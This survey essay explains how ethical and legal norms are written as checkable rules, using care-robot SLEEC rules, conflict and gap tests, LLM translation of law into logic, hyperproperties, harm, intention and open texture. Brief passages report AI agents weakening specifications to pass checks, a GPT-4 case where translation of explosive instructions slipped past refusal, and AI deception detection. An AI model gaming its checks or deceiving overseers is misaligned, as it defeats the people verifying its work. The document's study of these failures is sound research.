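| minute 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 4 | none |
| minute 2 | 2 and 4 | 0 and 4 | none |
| minute 3 | 3 and 5 | 0 and 4 | after 4, up to 5 |

These figures use the four-minute ban in the rule as printed. In the accompanying text, Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes and say that any alarm within three minutes of the fall causes a conflict. That cannot be right for either version, since a three-minute ban would cause a conflict only if the alarm came within the first minute.

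Their repair shortens the ban to one minute. R2 always allows two minutes for the call, so the robot now has at least one minute in which it may call if an alarm follows the fall.

R3 has a second fault, which is that it forbids the call when the person is unconscious and cannot assent, because *humanAssents* is then false. The over-restriction test finds this fault if the team has listed as a purpose getting help within four minutes to a fallen person who has not assented, because no trace can achieve that purpose and fulfil R3.

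Shortening the ban would be enough to pass this test, because the robot could then call at minute 2. But it would only be allowed to call, not required to. To require the call, the rule has to distinguish somebody who refuses help from somebody who cannot answer. Calinescu and colleagues add a measure, *userResponsive*, and with it a new capability. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and check for a reaction. With its exception rewritten as a condition, the repaired rule, R3', has two parts:

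```
when HumanOnFloor and (humanAssents or not userResponsive)
then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

when HumanOnFloor and userResponsive and not humanAssents
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

If the user is unresponsive, the robot must now call within four minutes. If the user is responsive and does not assent, the robot must wait one minute, after which it may call or not.

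The drawback of this repair is that the robot now has to respect a refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for fire would not cover a fire that starts later, because SLEEC evaluates an exception when the trigger occurs. If the alarm goes off a minute after the fall, the ban stays in force. Calinescu and colleagues describe a robot in which a smoke alarm overrides the ban, but R3' does not contain that priority, and SLEEC has no way to rank one rule above another.

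R3' can also still conflict with R2 if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm goes off at minute 0, and 90 seconds later, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. The call is due by minute 2, but the ban lasts until minute 2.5. This is a conflict by N-Check's definition, and it arises whenever the fall comes at least one minute, but less than two, after an unanswered alarm. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids it. An exception for fire would work here, because the alarm is already ringing when the user falls.

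Teams should resolve conflicts before they test for gaps, as Feng and colleagues recommend, because a conflict can hide a gap. The original R2 and R3 conflict when a smoke alarm sounds within two minutes of a fall and the user has not assented, so no trace containing these events fulfils both rules. Suppose the team listed the concern that a user who has just refused help might be left in a burning house. For a fire in those two minutes, the insufficiency test would report that the rules prevent this outcome, even though they cannot stop a fire from starting.

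### What the tests found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried N-Check on nine projects, including the care robot, a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage system and a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Working in small teams, an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before running the tests. Each project took less than a minute to analyse on a laptop.

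| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | 0 |
| Conflict in some situations | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Over-restriction | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

The paper's abstract reports 62 faults, but these figures add up to 68. The teams also dismissed six reported gaps as spurious because they had worded the concerns too broadly, and someone may have subtracted those six twice.

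The manual review had probably removed the obvious contradictions, which would explain why no rule conflicted in every situation. The 20 remaining conflicts were much harder to see because each depended on particular values of two or three measures, out of the 20 to 33 that the projects used. Both over-restrictions were in a system for keeping drivers attentive, where the rules made two of the system's main purposes impossible.

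Insufficiency was the most common fault and appeared in every project. Teams often needed a long discussion to decide whether a reported gap mattered. One team, for example, had to decide whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors monitoring their health.

When the teams repaired their rules, 60% of the changes added a rule and 10% removed one. The team working on the car started with 19 rules and added 20. Each new rule can conflict with the old ones, so a team has to run the tests again after every repair.

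The participants said they would rather have used the tool while writing the rules, and that skipping the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours. They also wanted the tool to suggest repairs. These opinions warrant some caution because the participants were co-authors of the paper, although they had not developed the method. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool.

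In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) turned the method into an editor for rule writers. Users of the earlier version had lost time to misspelt event names, and its reports listed the value of every measure at every moment. The new version catches spelling mistakes and shows only the relevant measures. Four people tried both versions on different rule sets, and all understood and resolved faults faster with the new one. Gaps remained harder to repair than conflicts. A conflict report lists the rules that clash, but a gap may exist because a rule is missing. For gaps, the editor therefore lists existing rules that mention the same events. This helped when there were three such rules but not much when there were nine.

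### Language models as translators

Experienced coders report that they can formalize only four or five pages of law a day, according to *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025). Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of an Australian consumer protection code for telecoms companies into defeasible deontic logic, then compared the results with 52 rules written by experts.

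The models correctly labelled every act they identified as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, but had more trouble with whole rules. The best setups reproduced 69% of the experts' rules with matching conditions and consequences, and in the most precise setup, 81% of the model's rules matched one of the experts'. These scores are somewhat too harsh, because a rule counts as wrong if the experts left it out, even when the code supports it. They are also out of date, since the models included GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have far surpassed.

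The code says that a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or if the company has followed certain other clauses. One translation listed the four circumstances in which closing a complaint is permitted but omitted the general ban on closing one, so a company could close every complaint on arrival without violating any of the translated rules. Other translations replaced "or" with "and" between conditions, or added conditions that are not in the code.

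*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists further types of error, such as adding or dropping a "not", confusing "all" with "some", and reversing a conditional. Several of its categories come from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by human students, so people make such mistakes too. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes *like* in one formula and *likes* in another. A solver treats the two as unrelated, so an inference that needs them to match fails. A missing bracket does less harm because the solver rejects the formula and somebody notices, whereas a reversed conditional is well formed and nothing in the formula shows that it is wrong.

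Accuracy figures for translating English into logic depend heavily on who marks the translations. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) points out that GPT-4 scored about 52% on one benchmark and about 80% on another. In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025), a language model judged 97% of a set of translations correct, but a check by hand found that only 67% were.

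A person who checks a model's translation of a law, however carefully, may only be checking whether the model reads the law as they do. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* tests this with the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized. Listed companies have to state their status in their annual reports, which provided 10,901 real outcomes for comparison. A rule set written by hand for the study agreed with 89.1% of them. For 2015 to 2017, agreement was only 83–86% until the rules included a transitional provision that is not in the main text of the law, so a translator given only the main text will miss it.

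Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then wrote rules from different selections of the legal texts. Giving them exactly the right provisions improved their results less when measured against the companies' reports than when measured against the hand-written rules. The test's design explains part of this difference, but the difference also suggests that some of the apparent improvement was only closer agreement with the hand-written rules.

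Newer methods try to make the translation itself more reliable. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) splits the work into stages because models often confuse meaning with syntax when they have to produce logic directly. It uses 20 real traffic rules as a benchmark. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a small model on a large model's translations of policies that chatbots must follow. It reports better accuracy than prompting large models directly, at 5–20% of the running cost.

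### Language models as repairers

Language models can also supply background knowledge that a rule set lacks. For example, one rule might require a device to mute its notifications when the battery is low, while another requires it to send the user a warning. A person can see the conflict, but a solver treats *MuteNotifications* and *SendUserWarning* as unrelated names. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to propose relations between names, such as "these two events cannot happen together". The rule writers accepted 53 of its 103 proposals for the nine projects. With those added, the tests found 13 new faults. Six were conflicts that occur in every situation, which N-Check had not found in any of these rule sets before. Human review was essential because about half of the proposals were wrong, but it took no more than half an hour per project.

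*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* describes a tool that also suggests repairs. It uses a language model to generate a plain-English explanation of the conflict and two solutions from the rules and the counterexample. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a rule set with four planted faults. Both groups repaired all four with the tool, one of them in half the time. Each group repaired two without it, on a different rule set. Some of the suggestions contained syntax errors. The study counted a fault as repaired when the conflict was gone, and did not measure whether the new rules still expressed the intended norms.

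That omission matters because the easiest way to remove a conflict is to weaken a rule. Deleting R3 would end its conflict with R2, but it would also remove any protection for a user who refuses help. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in AI agents that write formal specifications of existing software. An agent that is rewarded for passing a check may weaken the specification until it passes. Specula therefore checks both that the specification allows everything the real program was observed to do and that it excludes states that would be errors. Using both checks, the agents found 249 bugs in 48 systems, all reproducible in the actual code.

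A team that lets a model repair its rules could similarly pair the over-restriction test, to detect rules that are too strict, with the insufficiency test, to detect rules that are too weak. The comparison is imperfect because Specula can observe a running program, while a team testing moral rules has only its own lists of purposes and concerns.

### Gaps that nobody listed

The insufficiency test finds a gap only if it breaches a concern on the team's list. With an empty list, every rule set passes. The 38 gaps in the N-Check study all involved harms that the teams had already thought of, and the study cannot show how many others there were. Participants in the elicitation experiment with the app and the dementia robot said that testing for gaps made them more confident that they had written "enough" rules, but this confidence was justified only for the concerns they had listed.

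R3' has a gap of this kind. Suppose that a user falls, says clearly that they don't want a call, and loses consciousness five minutes later. R3' uses the values of its measures at the time of the fall, when the user was responsive. After the first minute it requires nothing, so a robot that leaves the user unconscious on the floor all night fulfils the rule. To list this as a concern, the team would also need a new event:

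```
exists UserBecomesUnresponsive
while not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

A solver would find the gap immediately, but only after someone on the team had thought of the event and the concern and added them.

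## Norms whose violation no record of behaviour can settle

For some norms, a monitor cannot settle whether they were violated, even when their wording is clear, however many concerns a team lists and however good the sensors are. The monitor has only a finite record of what happened, while the verdict depends on the future, on other people's cases, on what would have happened otherwise, or on what the agent was trying to do.

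### Promises without a deadline

A man promises his mother that he will take her to the sea some day. Ten years pass without a trip. He has not broken the promise, because he could still take her tomorrow.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) explains what is unusual about such a duty. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable executions. If an execution stops, its last state repeats forever.

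- A *safety property* forbids something bad. If an execution is not in the property *P*, some finite beginning of it is already beyond repair, because no continuation of that beginning is in *P*.
- A *liveness property* requires something good. Every finite sequence *α* has some continuation *β* such that *αβ* is in *P*.

"Never read your sister's diary" is a safety property, because once the man has read it, nothing he does later can undo the violation. The promise of a trip is a liveness property. No finite trace can violate it, because every finite trace can be continued in a way that keeps the promise.

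The mother was presumably promised a trip before she dies. The safety part of that norm is that she does not die before the trip, and the liveness part is that the trip eventually takes place. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property *S* and a liveness property *L*. They take *S* to be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and *L* to contain every execution except those in *S* but not in *P*. Any execution in both *S* and *L* must then be in *P*, and they show that *L* is a liveness property. A monitor that can observe the relevant events can therefore detect violations of the safety part of any norm, but never of the liveness part. Here it can report the broken promise when the mother dies, which is too late to help her.

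Adding a deadline turns the whole duty into a safety property. If the rule requires a trip within two years, a trace with no trip by the end of that period violates the rule, and no later event can change that. Fornara and colleagues also make the practical argument that an obligation nobody can violate gives nobody an incentive to fulfil it.

But the rule no longer matches the promise. If the mother breaks her hip in the twenty-third month and they go in the twenty-sixth, her son has violated the rule, although she would probably say that he kept his word. A son who could have gone in the first month but waits until the last week complies with the rule. If the deadline passes without a trip, the rule requires nothing more, even though the promise still binds him. A fallback obligation to go within a further year would help with that, but it would require a second invented number.

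### Equal treatment

A housing office must treat similar applicants alike. Anna and Ben have nearly the same income, savings and family, and they apply for the same kind of flat. The office refuses Anna and accepts Ben. Neither file alone shows a violation, because the office may refuse everybody in that position or accept everybody in it.

No rule about single files can express the norm that an office must treat Anna and Ben equally. Such a rule would have to define a set *P* of acceptable files such that the office treats Anna and Ben equally exactly when all its files are in *P*.

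- An office that refuses both treats them equally, so Anna's refusal is in *P*.
- An office that accepts both treats them equally, so Ben's acceptance is in *P*.
- An office that refuses Anna and accepts Ben then has only acceptable files, so it counts as treating them equally. It does not, so there is no such set.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such requirements, mainly for computer security. An ordinary property is a set of traces. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of traces, so it specifies which whole systems are acceptable. Here it includes the office that refuses both applicants and the one that accepts both, but not the one that accepts only Ben. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the logics for writing these norms. The best known, HyperLTL, adds "for all traces" and "for some trace" to temporal logic.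 In slightly simplified notation, equal treatment becomes:

∀*π* ∀*π*′: similar(*π*, *π*′) → always (accepted(*π*) ↔ accepted(*π*′))

Suppose a norm requires the office to accept both or neither of any two similar applicants. Two files are enough to prove a violation, so Clarkson and Schneider call such a norm 2-safety. They prove that one can check it as an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. An auditor with access to the office's software could do much the same by submitting pairs of invented applications.

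A monitor has to make do with the people who actually apply. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, describe one that stores every past decision and compares each new one with them. If *D*(*x*) is the decision for an applicant with data *x*, the norm is:

distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε* → distance(*D*(*x*), *D*(*x*′)) ≤ *δ*

Applicants whose data differ by at most *ε* must get results that differ by at most *δ*. When the monitor finds a violation, it lists the similar earlier applicants who got a different result, so that experts can examine the cases. It needs no access to the decision-making software's internals, and it took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision for models with more than 350 million parameters. It found violations in all but a few of the tests. Training methods designed to prevent violations reduced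 their number but did not reliably eliminate them.

The method requires the office to keep everyone's data, which may conflict with a duty to protect their privacy. A clean record also does not show the software is fair, because the two people whose cases would have exposed a bias may never have applied.

The rule writers also have to define "similar". Suppose the office has a published income limit of €25,000, Anna earns €25,100, Ben earns €24,900, and *ε* allows a difference of €500. The office has applied its limit correctly, yet the monitor reports a violation. Any cut-off can produce such pairs, so a strict reading of this norm would rule out every income limit and pass mark. The rule writers could exempt pairs on opposite sides of a published limit, but then the monitor could not detect an unfair limit.

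Some norms about groups cannot be refuted by any finite set of observations. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a requirement that a system's mean response time, over all its executions, be at most one second. However slow the system has been, enough quick responses later would bring the mean within the limit. An office that must accept men and women at the same rate could likewise claim that future decisions will make the rates equal.

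Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate such rates statistically in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, for example for a bank's loans and a college's admissions. They assume that the system moves between states with fixed but unknown probabilities. Some of their monitors bound the error at each moment separately, and others bound it over the whole run at once. The second guarantee is stronger and suits a monitor that may raise an alarm at any time, since each new check of the data is another chance of a false alarm. These monitors can discard individual decisions and keep only a few summary figures, but their verdicts are never certain.

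Confidentiality is harder still. Suppose a care robot must not let visitors find out that its user is ill. Then every possible course of events in which the user is ill must look the same to a visitor as some other possible course in which the user is well. A recording of the visit cannot show whether that other course was possible.

Restricting the robot can cause a violation. If it brings tablets to ill users and sometimes brings vitamins to healthy ones in the same sort of cup, a visitor cannot tell from the cup whether a user is ill. If the engineers remove the vitamin service, the visitor can tell that anyone who receives a cup is ill. Removing possible behaviours can never make a system violate a property of single traces, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can make a system violate a hyperproperty.

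### Harm and failing to prevent it

Whether an agent has violated a norm against causing harm depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted, or had taken some default action. To make this comparison, a program needs a *causal model*, a set of equations that determine what would have followed from a different act.

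The simple comparison fails when something else would have caused the same damage. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the simple comparison implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Their own definition has two conditions. An act harms a person if

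- the outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being, and
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their definition of causation lets one hold other actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. If one then removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. They call this *strict harm* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

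They apply this to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead, eight seconds before a collision. The designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to react to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures the driver much less than the collision would have. Let the outcome be worth 1 to the driver if uninjured, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car, and let the default be 1.

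| Options in the causal model | What the alternative would have led to | Verdict on steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence or do nothing | Doing nothing: 0 | Harm, but not strict harm |
| The same, plus alerting the driver, who would have avoided both | Alerting the driver: 1 | Strict harm |

Both rows have the same trace. The manufacturer will prefer the first model and the driver the second. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute, and say that their analysis only shows precisely where it comes from. That is useful in court, but it does not let a monitor decide whether the norm was violated.

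Whether an agent harms someone by doing nothing depends largely on what is expected by default. They argue that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter's income depends on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, a care robot that fails to call for help after its user falls harms the user, while a robot vacuum cleaner with the same telephone connection has arguably only failed to help.

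Deciding whether harm occurred is also computationally hard in general, though Beckers and colleagues expect practical models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

Rule writers usually avoid this problem by naming acts instead of consequences. R2, for example, requires the emergency call and does not mention harm. The monitor therefore reports a violation if the robot doesn't call when it should, even if the smoke came from burnt toast and nobody was worse off. It reports no violation if the robot makes the call and then blocks the doorway.

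### Intention and deception

Whether an act was wrong can depend on why somebody did it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this into a test. An agent intended to cause an outcome *o* by an act *a* if some other act *a*′ would have been at least as good for the agent, had *o* been guaranteed to follow from *a*′ as well:

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed)

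EU is expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the results to the agent. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons for acting, none of which would have been enough alone. It excludes side effects by counting only a smallest set of outcomes that passes the test.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. The table adds invented numbers and a second Bob, who hates Alice and does not care about the money.

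| | Bob wants the money | Bob wants to destroy the car |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the insurance payment | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the car's destruction | 0 | 10 |
| Value of losing the garage | −4 | −4 |
| Total if he starts the fire | 6 | 6 |
| Total with no fire but a guaranteed payment | 10 | 0 |
| Total with no fire but the car destroyed anyway | 0 | 10 |
| Intended outcome | The payment | The car's destruction |

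Both Bobs do the same things in the same order, so a monitor that records only their acts could not tell them apart. It would also need information about how much each Bob values each outcome.

It would also need his beliefs. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

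The third missing input is the set of acts the agent could have chosen instead. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), whose definition Ward and colleagues build on, describes a man who can rescue either George or both Tom and Jim. He rescues George because rescuing the other two would ruin his new shoes. His act shows an intention to save George when it is compared only with doing nothing, and also an intention to spare his shoes when the comparison includes rescuing Tom and Jim.

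Identifying deception requires knowing what one person believed and intended, and what another came to believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates a formal definition of deception with a war game in which one side can defend or retreat and the other can attack or hold back. A weak defender deceives its opponent by defending if the opponent comes to believe that the defender is strong, the defender intends the opponent to hold back as a result, and the defender does not believe that it is strong. A monitor may be able to establish that a statement was false, but a lie and an honest mistake can leave the same record.

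Ward and colleagues also offer a test of intention that relies only on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome, and if the agent then changes its behaviour, the test counts that outcome as one the agent intended. They asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, whether somebody with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

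The behavioural test for intention can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence made the danger more obvious. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their first definition of intention if the agent always makes the best choice, whatever the experimenter changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet these conditions. A monitor in ordinary use also cannot run the test, because it cannot guarantee an outcome and then check whether the agent behaves differently.

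Good faith raises the same difficulty. Suppose an official must consult tenants before demolishing their building. One official wants to hear their views, and another has already decided and only wants to satisfy the law. Both hold the same meetings and take the same notes. If the law would count as satisfied even without the meetings, the second official would cancel them and the first would not. Legislators can require longer notice and written replies to objections, so that a sham consultation takes more work, but an official in bad faith can meet those requirements too.

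### Automating the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect makes permissibility depend on intention. It permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not a means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the bad.

Philosophers often discuss the doctrine using examples of runaway trolleys. In the standard case, an agent pulls a lever that diverts a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the "loop" case, the side track rejoins the main one, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case.

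The test of intention can separate the two cases. In the standard case, if the man were certain to die whatever the agent did, the agent would still have to pull the lever to save the five, so the man's death is a side effect. In the loop case, if the trolley were certain to hit the man whatever the agent did, the five would be safe without the lever, so the agent intended the hit.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord wrote versions of the doctrine in a logic with operators for belief, intention and obligation, and simulated trolley cases with it. They also proposed adding the doctrine as a checking layer to other AI systems, if those systems expose some of the internal information the check needs. A monitor that receives only a trace of behaviour lacks that information.

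Even with full information, the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up events. Suppose the model of the loop case has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death. If his death were certain but the hit were not, the agent would still have to pull the lever, so the death fails the test of intention and only the hit passes. The agent could then claim to have intended the hit but not the death. Better software will not remove this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

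### Guarantees about everything a program will do

A regulator may want a guarantee in advance that a care robot's software will never reveal a secret. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits such guarantees. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether that program has the property.

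The proof for this example is short. Suppose there were a checker that could decide, for every program, whether it ever reveals the secret.

1. Take any program *Q*.
2. Write a new program that runs *Q* with its output suppressed and then reveals the secret.
3. The new program reveals the secret exactly if *Q* eventually stops.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

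The theorem also applies to questions unrelated to morality, such as whether a program ever prints the letter "a", which no algorithm can decide for every program. Some things can still be proved about individual programs. Engineers can write the robot's software in a way that makes a proof possible, and a regulator can reject any program that comes without one, though this will exclude some harmless programs.

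Another reply is to put a filter between the program and the outside world. If the filter blocks every message that contains the user's diagnosis, no such message gets out, whatever the program does. Only the filter has to be proved correct, and it can be small and simple. But it stops only the wordings its designers anticipated. A monitor, unlike a filter, gives no guarantee about all future conduct. It checks only a single run, which is easy for a rule like R2.

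Rice's theorem also does not apply to designs with a fixed, finite number of states. Finkbeiner reports that a model checker can decide whether such a design satisfies any given HyperLTL norm. Checking equal treatment, which involves only "all" traces, takes comparatively little computation. Checking confidentiality, which requires "some" trace for every trace, takes more, and each further switch between "all" and "some" adds another exponential to the computation needed. Deciding whether norms are consistent with one another is harder than checking a design against them. No general method exists for deciding the consistency of norms with the "all, then some" pattern, so these norms cannot have a complete counterpart to the conflict tests for SLEEC rules.

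For the systems people most want guarantees about, size is a more serious obstacle than undecidability. Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check all its states, but a single kilobyte can be in 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, different states. Gupta and colleagues note that methods for verifying the robustness of neural networks usually fail above about 1,000 neurons.

For each of these norms, rule writers can check something related instead:

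| Norm | Obstacle | Workaround | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your promise some day | Every finite trace has an acceptable continuation | Set a deadline | The rule condemns justified delay and tolerates idle delay |
| Treat similar people alike | One person's file cannot show a violation | Store all decisions and compare them | Loss of privacy; somebody must define "similar" |
| Accept both groups at the same rate | Later decisions could even out the rates | Estimate the rates statistically | The verdict is uncertain and rests on assumptions about the system |
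| Do not reveal the illness | The verdict depends on courses of events that did not happen | Check the design with a model checker | Engineers need an accurate finite model |
| Do not cause harm | The verdict depends on what would have happened otherwise | Add a causal model, or ban particular acts | People dispute the model; a list of acts misses some harms and bans harmless conduct |
| Do not deceive; act in good faith | The trace lacks beliefs, aims and alternatives | Experiment on the agent, or require outward signs of good faith | Behaviour can change for other reasons; people can fake the signs |
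| Never do this, whatever the program | No method works for every program | Accept only provable programs, add a filter, or monitor each run | Useful programs are excluded; filters miss unforeseen cases; a monitor gives no advance guarantee |

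## Norms whose terms call for judgement

People can agree about what happened and still disagree about whether it broke a norm. Suppose a care robot reminds its user, in front of her grandson, to change her incontinence pad. The trace contains the robot's words, the time and the names of everyone in the room. If the norm is "do not humiliate the user", this information is not enough to determine whether the robot broke it. A monitor has to output yes or no, so somebody must decide what counts as humiliation, either before the rule is used or each time a case comes up.

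### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Whoever applies the rule to a doubtful case has to make a choice, because the wording does not settle it.

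Hart later called this feature of words *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A vague word such as "tall" already has borderline cases, while an open-textured word may have none until something new appears that nobody considered when they settled its meaning, such as a delivery robot in a park whose rules were written in 1958.

A program can apply the park rule only if somebody defines "vehicle". Suppose the definition is "anything that has a motor and weighs more than 50 kg":

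| What arrives at the gate | Verdict under the definition | What a park keeper would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Family car | Violation | Keep it out |
| Motorised wheelchair, 120 kg | Violation | Let it in |
| Ambulance answering a call | Violation | Let it in |
| Electric scooter, 15 kg, at 25 km/h | No violation | Keep it out |
| Horse and cart | No violation | Keep it out |

The definition classifies everything that could ever arrive, including things nobody has invented yet. But it classifies some things wrongly where the English word would have left room for doubt. Whoever writes the rule can add exceptions for wheelchairs and ambulances, but only after thinking of them.

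Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, argued that even the core is unsafe. Suppose some veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle. But *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) explains Fuller's argument that if the rule exists to keep visitors safe, the memorial falls outside it because it poses no comparable risk. If Hart is right, rule writers can encode the core and refer doubtful cases to a person, but if Fuller is right, they can't safely leave any group of cases to the program, because one can't tell what a rule covers without asking what it is for.

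In the experiments in that paper, both a rule's text and its purpose affected whether lay people thought somebody had broken it, but the text had the stronger effect. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes a larger study, with more than 5,000 participants in 15 countries. Legal experts in that study read rules more literally than lay people did, and participants became more literal when they had to reach the same answer as a partner without communicating. This is a reasonable argument for literal rules, since people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still rely on the same wording, but it doesn't solve the problem of cases like the ambulance.

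### Rules, standards and words like "cruel"

Lawyers distinguish two ways of writing a norm. A *bright-line rule* settles in advance what people must do, as in "do not exceed 75 miles per hour". A *standard* leaves much of that to whoever judges the case afterwards, as in "drive at a reasonable and prudent speed".

Montana has tried both a speed rule that calls for judgement and a numerical limit. From late 1995, drivers of cars on its highways had no numerical limit in the daytime and only had to drive at a reasonable and prudent speed. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour but offered no opinion about what speed would have been lawful. The state's Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1998 because it was too vague for drivers to know what it required, and the legislature then set a limit of 75. That limit is too high in fog and perhaps too low on an empty,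 straight road, but drivers know what speed it allows.

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that a bright-line rule takes more work to draw up, while a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it. Bright-line rules are therefore more worthwhile for conduct that is frequent and much the same each time. Driving is like this, but conversation between a robot and its user is frequent and hardly ever the same.

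Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, argues that software acts according to rules rather than standards. A programmer encoding "reasonable speed" must choose numbers or a formula, and the result is a bright-line rule. Surden, in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, observes that some areas of law produce much more predictable outcomes than others, and argues that a program can model an area of law if officials have little leeway in deciding cases. Personal income tax is a common example.

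Evaluative words such as "cruel", "fair" and "reasonable" are harder to define than "vehicle", because applying them requires a judgement about what matters. A list of painful acts would not define cruelty, since a dentist may cause severe pain without being cruel, and a son may be cruel to his mother by refusing to speak to her for a month.

The care robot's rule about meals already depends on an evaluation. In R1, *userOccupied* is true if the user is busy with something that the robot should not interrupt. The rule looks exact only because whoever programs the measure is left to decide whether the robot should interrupt a prayer, a nap, or the last five minutes of a football match.

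### A speed limit, written 52 times

Programmers can disagree about how to encode even a rule with no evaluative words, such as a numerical speed limit. When Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 programmers encode one, the programmers disagreed widely about how many tickets the same driver deserved.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks to write their programs. The researchers gave them speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits put together by hand. One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Another group also worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

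To see how the counts can differ so much, suppose the limit is 50 and the car's eight speed readings are 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 56, 57 and 49.

| How the programmer reads the limit | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 is an offence | 5 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 is an offence | 2 |
| The same, but only readings more than 5 over the limit count | 1 |
| The same, but only readings more than 10 over the limit count | 0 |

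The speed limit is exact, but the statute doesn't specify how to count offences, so none of these programs contains a bug. The first method can produce absurd totals when readings are continuous. Hartzog and colleagues report that a typical driver could have received over 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any given day.

Most officers ignore drivers who are only a few miles per hour over the speed limit, and drivers rely on this. The norm people live by is therefore looser than the statute, a difference Hartzog described to Ars Technica as "law on the books and law on the street." A program that encodes the statute exactly would enforce a stricter rule than drivers have experienced before.

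Even a speed limit has an exception that calls for judgement. American courts recognise a defence of necessity for people who broke the law to avoid a more serious harm. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital. To apply this defence, a monitor would have to compare the danger to the passenger with the danger to others on the road. No legislator could list in advance every emergency in which the comparison favours the driver.

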